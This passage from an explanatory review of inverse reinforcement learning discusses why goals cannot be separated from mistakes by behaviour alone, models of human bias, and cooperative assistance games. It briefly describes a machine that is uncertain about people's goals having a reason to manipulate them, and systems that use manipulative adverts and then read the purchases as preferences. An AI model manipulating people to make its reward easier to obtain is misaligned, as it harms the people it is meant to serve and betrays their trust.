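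### Is the sensible reading more complex?

The sensible pair, the one that agrees with human judgement about what someone wants and where they go wrong, could still be among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is not, but they have not proved this, which is their Conjecture 9. They describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative, because nobody can write the sensible pair down.

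One argument is that the pair of preferences and behavioural model has to contain a lot of information. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Most people would call this a mistake, but the behavioural model has to specify the exact size of the effect for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It has to do the same for every other bias.

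Much of the information needed to separate goals from mistakes also seems to be missing from the policy. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So any account of a person's mistakes depends partly on who wrote it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates goals from mistakes.

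Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Human behaviour is complicated, so every program that generates it will be long, and the sensible pair may be very long and still be the shortest. If the shortest program works by representing what the person wants and how they plan, the degenerate pairs have to contain that program plus a few extra lines. A search through programs in order of length would then find the sensible pair first, and Proposition 7 does not rule this out. Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much. One could describe the universe as an empty void plus a law that exactly this history happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

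Armstrong replied that the sensible pair contains more information than the policy does. It can be used to calculate how far the person falls short in every situation, which gives a long, irregular catalogue of mistakes. A program that yields both the policy and the catalogue should be longer than one for the policy alone, just as a compressed file of two unrelated pictures is larger than a file of one, unless some simple rule derives the catalogue from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because if behaviour really does come from goals and planning, the shortest program for the behaviour already includes the catalogue.

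Neither of them can settle this without knowing more about how brains produce behaviour. If a brain has fairly separate parts for wanting and planning, Kokotajlo could be right. If it is a mix of habits and drives without clear divisions, the shortest program probably has no part that looks like a reward function. Either way, his objection affects only the conjecture, not Theorem 1 or Proposition 8.

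In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong gives another reason to treat physics differently from preference inference. A theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts would be silly but harmless, because anyone who used it would make the same predictions as a physicist. Two reward functions can also predict exactly the same human behaviour, but machines that maximise them may do vastly different things.

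### How much depends on the constant

All these comparisons hold only to within c bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann never give a value for c. Even a small value could matter, because ten extra bits make a pair 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. If the reversed reading of a person always took ten bits more than the sensible one, an observer who favoured simplicity would choose the sensible reading with great confidence. But there is little reason to expect the reversed reading to be the longer one. A program could store someone's goals as penalties to avoid instead of rewards to seek. If the observer took those penalties for the reward function, the reversed reading would be shorter, because the sensible reading would need extra minus signs.

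The constant also depends on the programming language. In a language where the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair, no pair is simpler. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Propositions 7 and 8 therefore apply only to languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call c-reasonable, in which converting one pair to another takes at most c bits, for some c that seems low. Ordinary programming languages should qualify. A language with human psychology already built in might not, but choosing such a language would itself be a substantial assumption about people.

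Reviewers raised some of these points about the draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. One reviewer called it a strong and unjustified assumption that the sensible pair is complex, and noted that a large constant would put an enormous number of pairs among "the simplest". The reviewer also thought the regret bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved. But the reviewer found Armstrong and Mindermann's defence of the complexity assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version presents the claim about complexity as a conjecture, though it still gives no upper limit for the constant c.

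Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims without any human data, and pointed out that existing IRL methods perform nearly as well as the people they learn from even when they fail to infer the true reward. Human data would help with the conjecture, but Theorem 1 doesn't depend on it, and performing nearly as well as people is not enough for alignment.

### Normative assumptions

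Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the behavioural model that nobody could derive from observing behaviour. One example is "People often eat cake against their better judgement". People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some such assumptions.

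They compare the problem to the philosopher David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Behaviour is part of what is, while the reward function sets out what the machine ought to bring about. The comparison is imperfect, since what somebody wants looks like a fact about them, and scientists routinely infer facts they cannot observe directly. It fits better when a machine has to decide which of a person's inclinations to serve and which to correct.

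A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. They may wish they didn't but be unable to wake up without it, so a helpful machine would help them cut down. The same person has never tried heroin. An observer could call that a mistake, because after trying heroin the person would act as if they wanted it. This reading and the reading that the person doesn't want heroin can both predict their behaviour perfectly. Almost everyone would reject the idea that avoiding heroin is a mistake, because of what they think is good for people.

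These judgements matter even more when the machine can change what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts, observe them buying the products, and infer that they like what they bought. The purchases are the same whether the customers are acting rationally on a real desire or the adverts have overridden their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a machine uncertain about people's goals may have a reason to manipulate them. If it gives a small probability to a goal that is very easy to satisfy, its expected reward may be higher if it makes people act on that goal than if it leaves them alone.

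A few assumptions will probably not be enough to separate goals from mistakes. Armstrong accepts that two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but he expects others that are almost as bad to take their place. He thinks a programmer who excluded all of those would have more or less specified the sensible pair by hand.

### The principle of charity

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem long before IRL existed. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to understand a speaker without knowing her language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, when she says "Es regnet", she does so partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what she believes about the weather. The interpreter has to work out both the meaning and the belief from the same evidence, just as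 an observer of behaviour has to work out both the goal and the mistakes.

Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs and desires roughly like the interpreter's own. If the speaker says "Es regnet" when it is raining, she probably believes that it is raining, so the sentence probably means "It is raining."

Davidson accepted that some ambiguity would remain. A speaker who calls emeralds "blue" may mean green by the word, or she may wrongly believe that emeralds are blue. He thought that no fact could settle which reading was right, and that the choice mattered no more than the one between Fahrenheit and Celsius, as long as the interpreter stuck to one. The choice may not matter to someone who only wants to describe her. But if she asks a machine for blue paint, it should bring green paint on the first reading and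 blue paint on the second.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave his interpreter much more information: every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body. He thought the interpreter would still need constraints on what to conclude, and proposed six. Two of them bear on goals and mistakes. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under Lewis's version of the principle of charity, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, which in practice means roughly what the interpreter would have believed and desired after a life like Karl's. Lewis anticipated the complaint that this is only the interpreter's opinion, and replied that it would be no better to go by an opinion the interpreter doesn't hold.

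The Rationalization Principle rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs, because neither gives Karl a reason for anything he does. It allows the greedy pair, which makes all his actions perfectly rational. The Principle of Charity rules out the greedy pair, because hardly anyone's only desire is to do whatever they happen to do.

For Lewis, such constraints are platitudes that help define the words "belief" and "desire". He was confident that if two very different readings of Karl ever satisfied all the known constraints perfectly, some constraints must still be missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are compatible with that view, and their search for normative assumptions could be seen as a search for the missing constraints. But Lewis allowed that when no reading fits perfectly, there may be several equally good compromises, such as when interpreting the confused desires of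 a compulsive thief. Anyone who regularly acts against their own goals is in a similar position, so Lewis's confidence offers little help with the people whose mistakes matter most. To use his platitudes in an AI system, a programmer would also have to turn them into code.

### Asking people and looking inside their heads

Asking the person who eats cake whether they would rather have soup only produces more behaviour, because a complete policy includes what people say as well as what they eat. The indifferent model predicts the words "I wish I ate more soup" as accurately as any other model does. To count the answer as evidence about the reward function, the observer has to make the normative assumption that the person knows what they want and is telling the truth. Most people would accept this assumption about soup, but it becomes less safe when people have reasons to deceive others or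 themselves.

Brains offer evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, and neither reading makes Alice irrational.

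If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. This would settle the matter, provided that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning. Brains do not come with labelled variables, so somebody would first have to work out what their parts represent. (One could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann think that this already relies on many assumptions about how people behave.)

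The AI researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Armstrong answered that it would, but only partly. He distinguishes knowing what an agent does, knowing the mechanism that makes it do so, and knowing which parts of the mechanism are beliefs, preferences or planning. Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and simplicity is a good guide to which one is real. But there are also many ways to label the parts of a single mechanism, and there he thinks simplicity fails again. Extra assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, can narrow the choice. A few of these might be enough for a machine to sort a brain into sensible parts, but beliefs, preferences and biases might also be too entangled for even a large number of examples to separate them.

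In the discussion of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter called Veedrac rejects the idea that preferences depend on labels. Veedrac insists that they prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be wrong about the world. Veedrac compares the many possible reward functions to the many possible temperature scales. On a scale that runs downwards, maximising the number makes things colder, but this does not make heat a matter of opinion.

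Armstrong argues that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation, not a fact. People find one interpretation of each other natural because evolution gave them what he calls an empathy machine, which they use to predict other people and to judge what they want. A superintelligent AI without one might predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, and Armstrong says the AI "would not be wrong".

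Veedrac's example is hard to deny, and a theory linking brain states to pleasure and pain might one day rule out the reverse reading of a person in agony. But most of what an AI system would need to know about people is less clear-cut. Even if there is a fact about whether somebody wants to give up coffee, the observer still needs a way to recognise it, so the practical problem is much the same on either view.

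### Recent uses of the result

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as a reason why human values are so hard to specify, and examines how accurate a machine's version of them has to be. In its example, a machine controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The machine has the first three values right but values the crash at 1, so it causes the crash.

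They prove that one such error can be enough to cause the worst possible outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite and people neither value them all equally nor consider any of them perfect. Like the half-maximal regret bound, this result describes the worst case, and a typical error might do much less harm. But it shows why getting most of someone's values right may not be good enough for a machine that optimises very hard.

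Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions and enough data would make it possible to infer people's preferences. They saw many options to explore between assuming that people are noisily rational, which is too strong, and assuming only that simple explanations are more likely, which is too weak. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes from their theorem that a method has to either assume a behavioural model, as most do, or learn one from data. It proposes a method that learns one.

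## The view that human mistakes can be modelled or learned

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long their work will take, a pattern psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who knows this will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time, whereas one who treats all mistakes as random noise cannot rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

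Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use this example to explain why a machine needs a model of how people go wrong. Many human mistakes follow patterns, so a learner with a model of those patterns could infer the goal behind flawed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns inference from behaviour alone. Researchers who take this view also use other information, such as findings from psychology or examples in which they already know the person's goal. Whatever they add contains a normative assumption, though it can be hard to spot.

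### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2016) uses a model of behaviour in which people can hold false beliefs and give in to temptation.

They describe temptation as hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If each step is a day and k is above 1, the person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50, and then switches to wanting the one apple when day 50 arrives.

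What such a person does also depends on whether they see the change of mind coming. A naive agent expects to go on valuing things as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts its future choices correctly. Both rate an action by

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

where U is the utility of the step and a′ is the action the agent expects to take next. The naive agent expects to choose a′ by today's discounted values, with the delay still at d + 1. The sophisticated agent knows that the delay will have shrunk to 0 by then. Both then pick actions by the exponential rule of Boltzmann rationality.

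Suppose that Alice and Beth are both choosing between a doughnut shop three steps away and a vegetarian café two steps beyond it. Doughnuts bring 6 on arrival and −3 a step later. The café brings nothing on arrival and 10 a step later. With k = 1, their values are:

| Position | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 − 3/5 = 0.9 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6 − 3/2 = 4.5 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

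Alice is naive, so she sets out for the café without foreseeing that she will go into the doughnut shop on the way. Beth is sophisticated, so she knows that the direct route would end in doughnuts, which are worth 0.9 to her now. She takes a detour that avoids the shop, because it is worth 10/10 = 1 even though it is three steps longer.

Evans and colleagues reversed this reasoning. Their program uses Bayes' theorem to work out how well many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent each explain an observed walk. From a walk like Alice's, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. If there is a closed noodle shop on the way, a walk like Beth's could also mean that she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed.

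In one test, the program saw someone eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, and gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts from the same record and treats the café visit as noise. The record resembles the three cakes and one soup that left an observer unable to choose between two models, but here the person also took Beth's detour on the way to the café, which makes little sense for someone who simply likes doughnuts. People who struggle with temptation often leave this kind of evidence because they also try to avoid being tempted.

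Evans and colleagues then checked whether people draw the same conclusions as the program. When 120 people knew that the walker had gone straight to the café on two earlier occasions, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both walks. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the same three explanations highest. In the test with three meals, 27 of 50 people (54%) thought that the walker preferred the café. This slim majority is weak support for the program's 0.59, but it counts against the idea that people judge preferences simply by what someone chooses most often.

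The program's definition of preference rests on the normative assumption that Alice's real preference is the one she would have without discounting, so the doughnuts are a lapse. Many people would agree, but someone could reply that Alice enjoys doughnuts and is entitled to change her mind. The experiments cannot settle this because they use people's judgements as the standard of correctness. Evans and colleagues named finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

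### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, covered many more biases by treating each one as a change to some part of the Bellman equation. If V(s) is the value of the best action in state s, the equation for a rational person is

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ τ(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Myopia changes how far ahead the person looks. One version lowers the discount factor γ. If an hour of tedious cooking (−1) leads to a good dinner tomorrow (2), the person cooks at γ = 0.9, because the total is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, but not at γ = 0.4, where the total is −1 + 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. Another version applies the equation only h times, so the person ignores everything more than h steps away.

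Optimism changes the transition function. The person thinks that good outcomes are more likely than they are:

τ_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ τ(s′ | s, a) exp( ω [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] )

With ω = 1, a person with equal chances of an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0 acts as if the better outcome had a probability of 73%. A negative ω represents a pessimist.

The illusion of control also changes the transition function, but without regard to whether an outcome is good:

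τ_n(s′ | s, a) = τ(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ_s″ τ(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

A plan that works 70% of the time seems to work 84% of the time at n = 2, and as n grows the person comes to believe that outcomes are certain. Values of n below 1 have the opposite effect, and at n = 0 every possible outcome seems equally likely.

Chan and colleagues made similar changes for random noise, hyperbolic discounting and the habit of judging an experience by its best moment. Their "prospect" bias, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, replaces a positive reward r with log(1 + r) and a negative reward of the same size with −c log(1 + r), where a high c means the person minds losses more than they enjoy gains.

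Chan and colleagues simulated people, because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or look up their true reward function. They generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. They gave a learning algorithm the type and strength of the simulated person's bias, and it used up to 30 observed actions to update the probability of each candidate reward function exactly by Bayes' theorem.

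Chan and colleagues found that every bias except the prospect type had at least one setting at which the learner did better with a biased person than with a rational one, although they had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Strong optimism (ω = 3.16) gave the best result, followed by the illusion-of-control formula at n = 0.1, which actually describes people who believe they have hardly any control. Results were much the same on a 5 by 5 grid with holes in the ice. These comparisons use the best setting of each bias, however, and many other settings made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

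### Why a mistake can reveal a preference

A rational person may do the same thing under many different reward functions, so their behaviour cannot show which one they have. In one of the grids, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole in the ice, and a reward of either 1 or 0 lies nearby. A rational person takes the long way round to the 4 in both cases. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the nearby reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so their short-sighted choice shows whether they value it.

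The same thing happened in a driving simulator. The driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the weight on speed could take four values. Drivers who planned 7 steps of a tenth of a second ahead merged in nearly the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead and put enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake the front car. In the table, information gain measures how much the behaviour revealed about which of the four weights was correct, up to a maximum of log 4, or 1.39. The last two columns, which come from a different inference method, show how closely the inferred weights matched the true ones and how well a car did by the true reward when it followed the inferred one. The best possible score in both columns is 1.

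| Planning horizon | Information gain | Match with true weights | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A gain of 0.696 is about what one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question (log 2 = 0.693), which fits the two kinds of behaviour. At horizon 7, the learner found out practically nothing. The inferred weights were far from the true ones, but a car that followed them still drove fairly well. (The method that produced the weights began its search at the true ones, which a real learner could not do.)

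Chan and colleagues also proved that there is no limit to how much random noise can help an observer infer preferences. Suppose one option is worth 0 and another is worth θ, a whole number from 1 up to some maximum. A rational person always takes the better option, so an observer learns nothing about θ from their choices. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which for β = 1 is 73% at θ = 1, 88% at θ = 2 and 95% at θ = 3. An observer who knows this probability exactly can calculate θ.

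However, this proof requires the observer to know β, since the choices reveal only the product βθ. The information about θ comes from the behavioural model as much as from the person's errors.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are uncertain rather than biased. It considers yes-or-no decisions in which a person weighs one kind of error against another, as when a doctor risks either treating a healthy patient or sending a sick one home. The doctor's decisions about borderline patients show which error they consider worse, whereas decisions based on conclusive tests would not. The paper proves that preferences become easier to identify as decisions become more uncertain, and that under some conditions they can be identified even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

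### When the learner has the wrong bias in mind

All these benefits depend on a correct behavioural model. Chan and colleagues repeated their tests with a learner that assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, whatever their actual bias. It did so badly that it could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its initial probabilities. The harm from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between biases.

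On the icy grid, for instance, a short-sighted person walks to a modest reward nearby because a bigger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes the person plans well apart from random mistakes concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. It becomes confident in something false, whereas a learner that had seen nothing would still be uncertain.

The model of human bias did not have to be perfect. When the learner knew the type of bias but had the wrong strength, it often did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better when it mistook one kind of myopia, a short planning horizon, for another, a low discount factor. This is encouraging because psychologists can more easily establish that people are short-sighted than measure how short-sighted each person is. But a rough model only reduces the error. Chan and colleagues note that a learner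 needs a precise model to learn more from biased people than from rational ones.

Chan and colleagues point out that a person with the prospect bias behaves exactly like a rational person whose rewards are the transformed ones, so choosing between the two descriptions takes a normative assumption. That assumption can change what a helpful machine should do. If someone turns down a fair bet because of a loss-aversion bias, the machine might place the bet for them, but if they really mind losing, it should leave their money alone. In the simulations, the original rewards were the true ones because Chan and colleagues had chosen them, but for a real person somebody has to decide which rewards are the true ones.

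### Learning the mistakes from data

Psychologists have not catalogued every human bias, and people show many of them at once. Shah and colleagues therefore tested whether a machine could learn the model of human behaviour. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers roughly imitate repeated applications of the Bellman equation. Training can adjust the network until it makes the same kinds of planning mistakes as a particular person.

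Both algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Otherwise, what the network learned in one task would not help in the next. Each needs a further assumption to get round the impossibility theorem.

The first algorithm assumes that somebody knows the person's true reward function in some of the tasks. It has two steps:

1. Train the network on the tasks with known rewards until it turns those rewards into the person's behaviour.
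2. Keep the network fixed and, for each remaining task, search for the reward function that makes it reproduce what the person did.

The second algorithm is not given any rewards, and instead assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then uses the network to make a first guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the guessed rewards together to fit the person's behaviour better. Because the network starts out modelling good planning, the algorithm is unlikely to infer that the person is trying to fail.

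Shah and colleagues tested both on 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator: optimal, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. Each also came in a noisy version. The score is the share of the best possible true reward that a perfect planner collects if it pursues the inferred reward. These are averages over the six kinds:

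| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned model, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned model, no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

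Overall, learning the behavioural model worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because neural networks are imprecise planners. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned models recovered roughly 87%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

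That conclusion fits the demonstrators without noise better than the noisy ones. Without noise, learning barely improved on assuming optimal behaviour, and the exact planner beat both even though its model was wrong for five of the six demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest this was because most biased demonstrators still ended up at the best square, and a learner that knows the best square can do well by going there and staying. Since the learner has only one thing to find, the task is a mild test of whether it understands someone's mistakes. For noisy demonstrators, the exact planner fell to 48.1% while the first algorithm reached 92.5%, so the benefit of learning was far greater than the loss.

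Shah and colleagues also tried the second algorithm without first training its network on optimal agents. The resulting network was the best at predicting an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids, with 72.4% correct, but its inferred rewards recovered only 2.6% of the possible reward. The exact planner predicted just 25.7% of actions, because several actions are often equally good, but recovered 98.1% of the reward. This illustrates the impossibility theorem in practice, since the most accurate model of the demonstrator's behaviour captured almost nothing of what the demonstrator wanted.

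In 2019 the networks' poor planning looked like the main obstacle. *Supervised Reward Inference* has since avoided it by training a network on pairs of behaviour and known reward. The network then infers a reward function directly from new behaviour, without modelling the person's planning. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, the method scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator.

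The method also works when the demonstrator is not attempting the task. In simulations of a robot arm picking up and placing an object, the demonstrator only gestured towards the goal. Training on the inferred rewards led to a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for training on the true rewards, while three standard imitation methods scored 0 or less. The method can also learn from a demonstrator who always reaches for a point directly opposite the goal. If the training examples pair these movements with the true goal, the network learns to reverse them.

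Because of this flexibility, the examples alone determine which goals the network treats as correct. If someone labelled the same movements with the opposite goals, the network would learn those just as readily. The mathematical guarantee also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on modelling people's suboptimality assumes their policy is fixed, whereas people learn and change.

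In a simulator, the true rewards are part of the program. Chan and colleagues explain why they are hard to obtain for people. An experimenter who wanted to pair people's behaviour with their rewards would have to find out the rewards, perhaps by asking. If the experimenter misjudged how biases affect people's answers, the reward labels would be wrong, and a network that reproduced them perfectly would still seem to have succeeded.

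### Recent models of attention and foresight

Two recent projects return to known psychological limits but study them in more realistic tasks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who can't attend to everything. A driver weighs the benefit of noticing each object against the mental effort, and is biased towards some objects and away from others. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice.

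Researchers simulated a driver in a simple driving game who tended to ignore icy patches, and gave a standard IRL method the true reward function. The method could fit the driving only by adding a bonus for driving on ice and adjusting the noise and the discount rate. Even the best fit was poor. It produced a driver who moved more randomly, sometimes missed the goal and largely avoided a patch that the original driver often crossed. So inattention can affect behaviour in ways that a preference for ice does not explain, at least when the added reward has such a simple form.

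With the correct model, Banerjee and colleagues could estimate simulated drivers' biases from about 12 minutes of driving in scenes from real roads. But they assumed throughout that they knew the driver's reward function, and therefore what counted as a mistake. They left the harder problem of inferring rewards and biases together for future work.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, attempt that joint inference with data from 52 people who crossed simulated roads and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. Their method learns one reward function together with several policies that plan different distances ahead. Another network estimates how much weight each policy gets in each situation, since people may not look as far ahead when a car is close.

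This raised the share of actions predicted correctly in unseen episodes from 54.9% to 64.7% for pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for drivers, compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Simple imitation, which infers no reward, was more accurate than both, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

The better behavioural model did not clearly lead to a better reward function. The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, and two runs of the same method agreed only about as well. Most of the improvement may therefore lie in the model of planning rather than in the inferred goals. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so Kim and colleagues could not check which method came closer to them.

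Kim and colleagues' method assumes that people depart from long-range planning because their foresight is limited. The model can attribute a pedestrian's hesitation at the kerb to how far ahead they are looking, but the pedestrian might just dislike being near cars. Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence in questionnaires. Among drivers, the change in estimated foresight near another car correlated with impulsivity at 0.42, after allowing for how well each person scored. Among pedestrians, a link between foresight and anxiety was no longer statistically significant after the same correction. Such evidence could eventually support the model's account of people's mistakes, but so far it is thin.

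*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the approach of Evans and colleagues to the choices of language models. It estimates their preferences along with their precision, their tendency to repeat themselves, their short-sightedness and their occasional lapses. Different combinations of preferences and these behavioural traits can explain the same choices, so the method averages over all plausible settings of the behavioural model instead of picking the best one. This makes the preference estimates suitably uncertain if the true behavioural model is among those considered.

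### Response times

Some researchers also look for evidence in how long people take to choose. They often use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other until the total reaches a threshold. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations, so a large difference produces a quick decision.

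Response times are most useful when one option is so much better that people almost always choose it, because their choices then reveal little about how much better it is. With the thresholds used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a person chooses the better option 99.3% of the time when it is better by 5, and practically always when it is better by 10. An observer would need hundreds of choices to tell these cases apart. But the average response time halves, from about 0.1 to 0.05 units, which is much easier to notice. The paper proves that a learner which sees only choices cannot adapt to every new person's reward function, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

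*ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference, for instance when choosing food. But the assumption that speed reflects how much someone values an option is again a normative one. A smoker reaches for a cigarette without thinking, and the person who keeps eating cake may take it quickly because it is on the counter. In both cases, a learner that relied on speed would treat the quick choice as stronger evidence that the habit was what the person wanted.

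### Letting a language model judge the mistakes

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model decide which human judgements to trust. They work with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns scores that explain their comparisons. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality with the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias affected the person's choice, and set

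β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which a comparison starts to lose much of its weight, and k controls how abruptly it does. β ranges from near 1 for comparisons that look sound to near 0 for those that look biased, which hardly affect the scores.

They tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, with simulated human judgements that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. The method ignores most of the biased judgements and doesn't need to reverse them, because the minority of sound judgements then determines the outcome.

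The improvement depended heavily on how well the language model recognised each bias. Where it picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four biases where it did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by at most one point. For some biases, the language model's verdicts were systematically backwards, and Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out where to reverse them. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that simplicity cannot distinguish an explanation of someone's behaviour from its opposite, and here Horter and colleagues used the labels to choose between the two.

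Horter and colleagues assume that the textbook answer is what people would prefer if they thought it over. This is reasonable for questions of fact. In their opening example, most people think that a politically active woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, and few would insist on the answer once they understood why. The assumption is less clearly reasonable for a bias like loss aversion, which may partly reflect what someone cares about. They acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people explicitly said, and reply that they reinterpret judgements only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That limits the risk, but it means that psychologists' standards of rationality determine which stated preferences count.

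## The view that people should teach the machine, not only be watched

The IRL methods described so far mostly assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them. But someone who makes coffee quickly while a robot watches teaches it very little. A person who wanted the robot to learn might explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to argue that the person and the machine should work out the goal together.

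They also mention a simpler flaw in plain IRL. A robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function as its own would want to drink coffee. In their model, as in Russell's three principles, the robot's only aim is to satisfy the person.

### The assistance game

Their model is now usually called an assistance game. (Their own name for it is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.) It extends a Markov decision process to two players, a person H and a robot R:

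⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, τ, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

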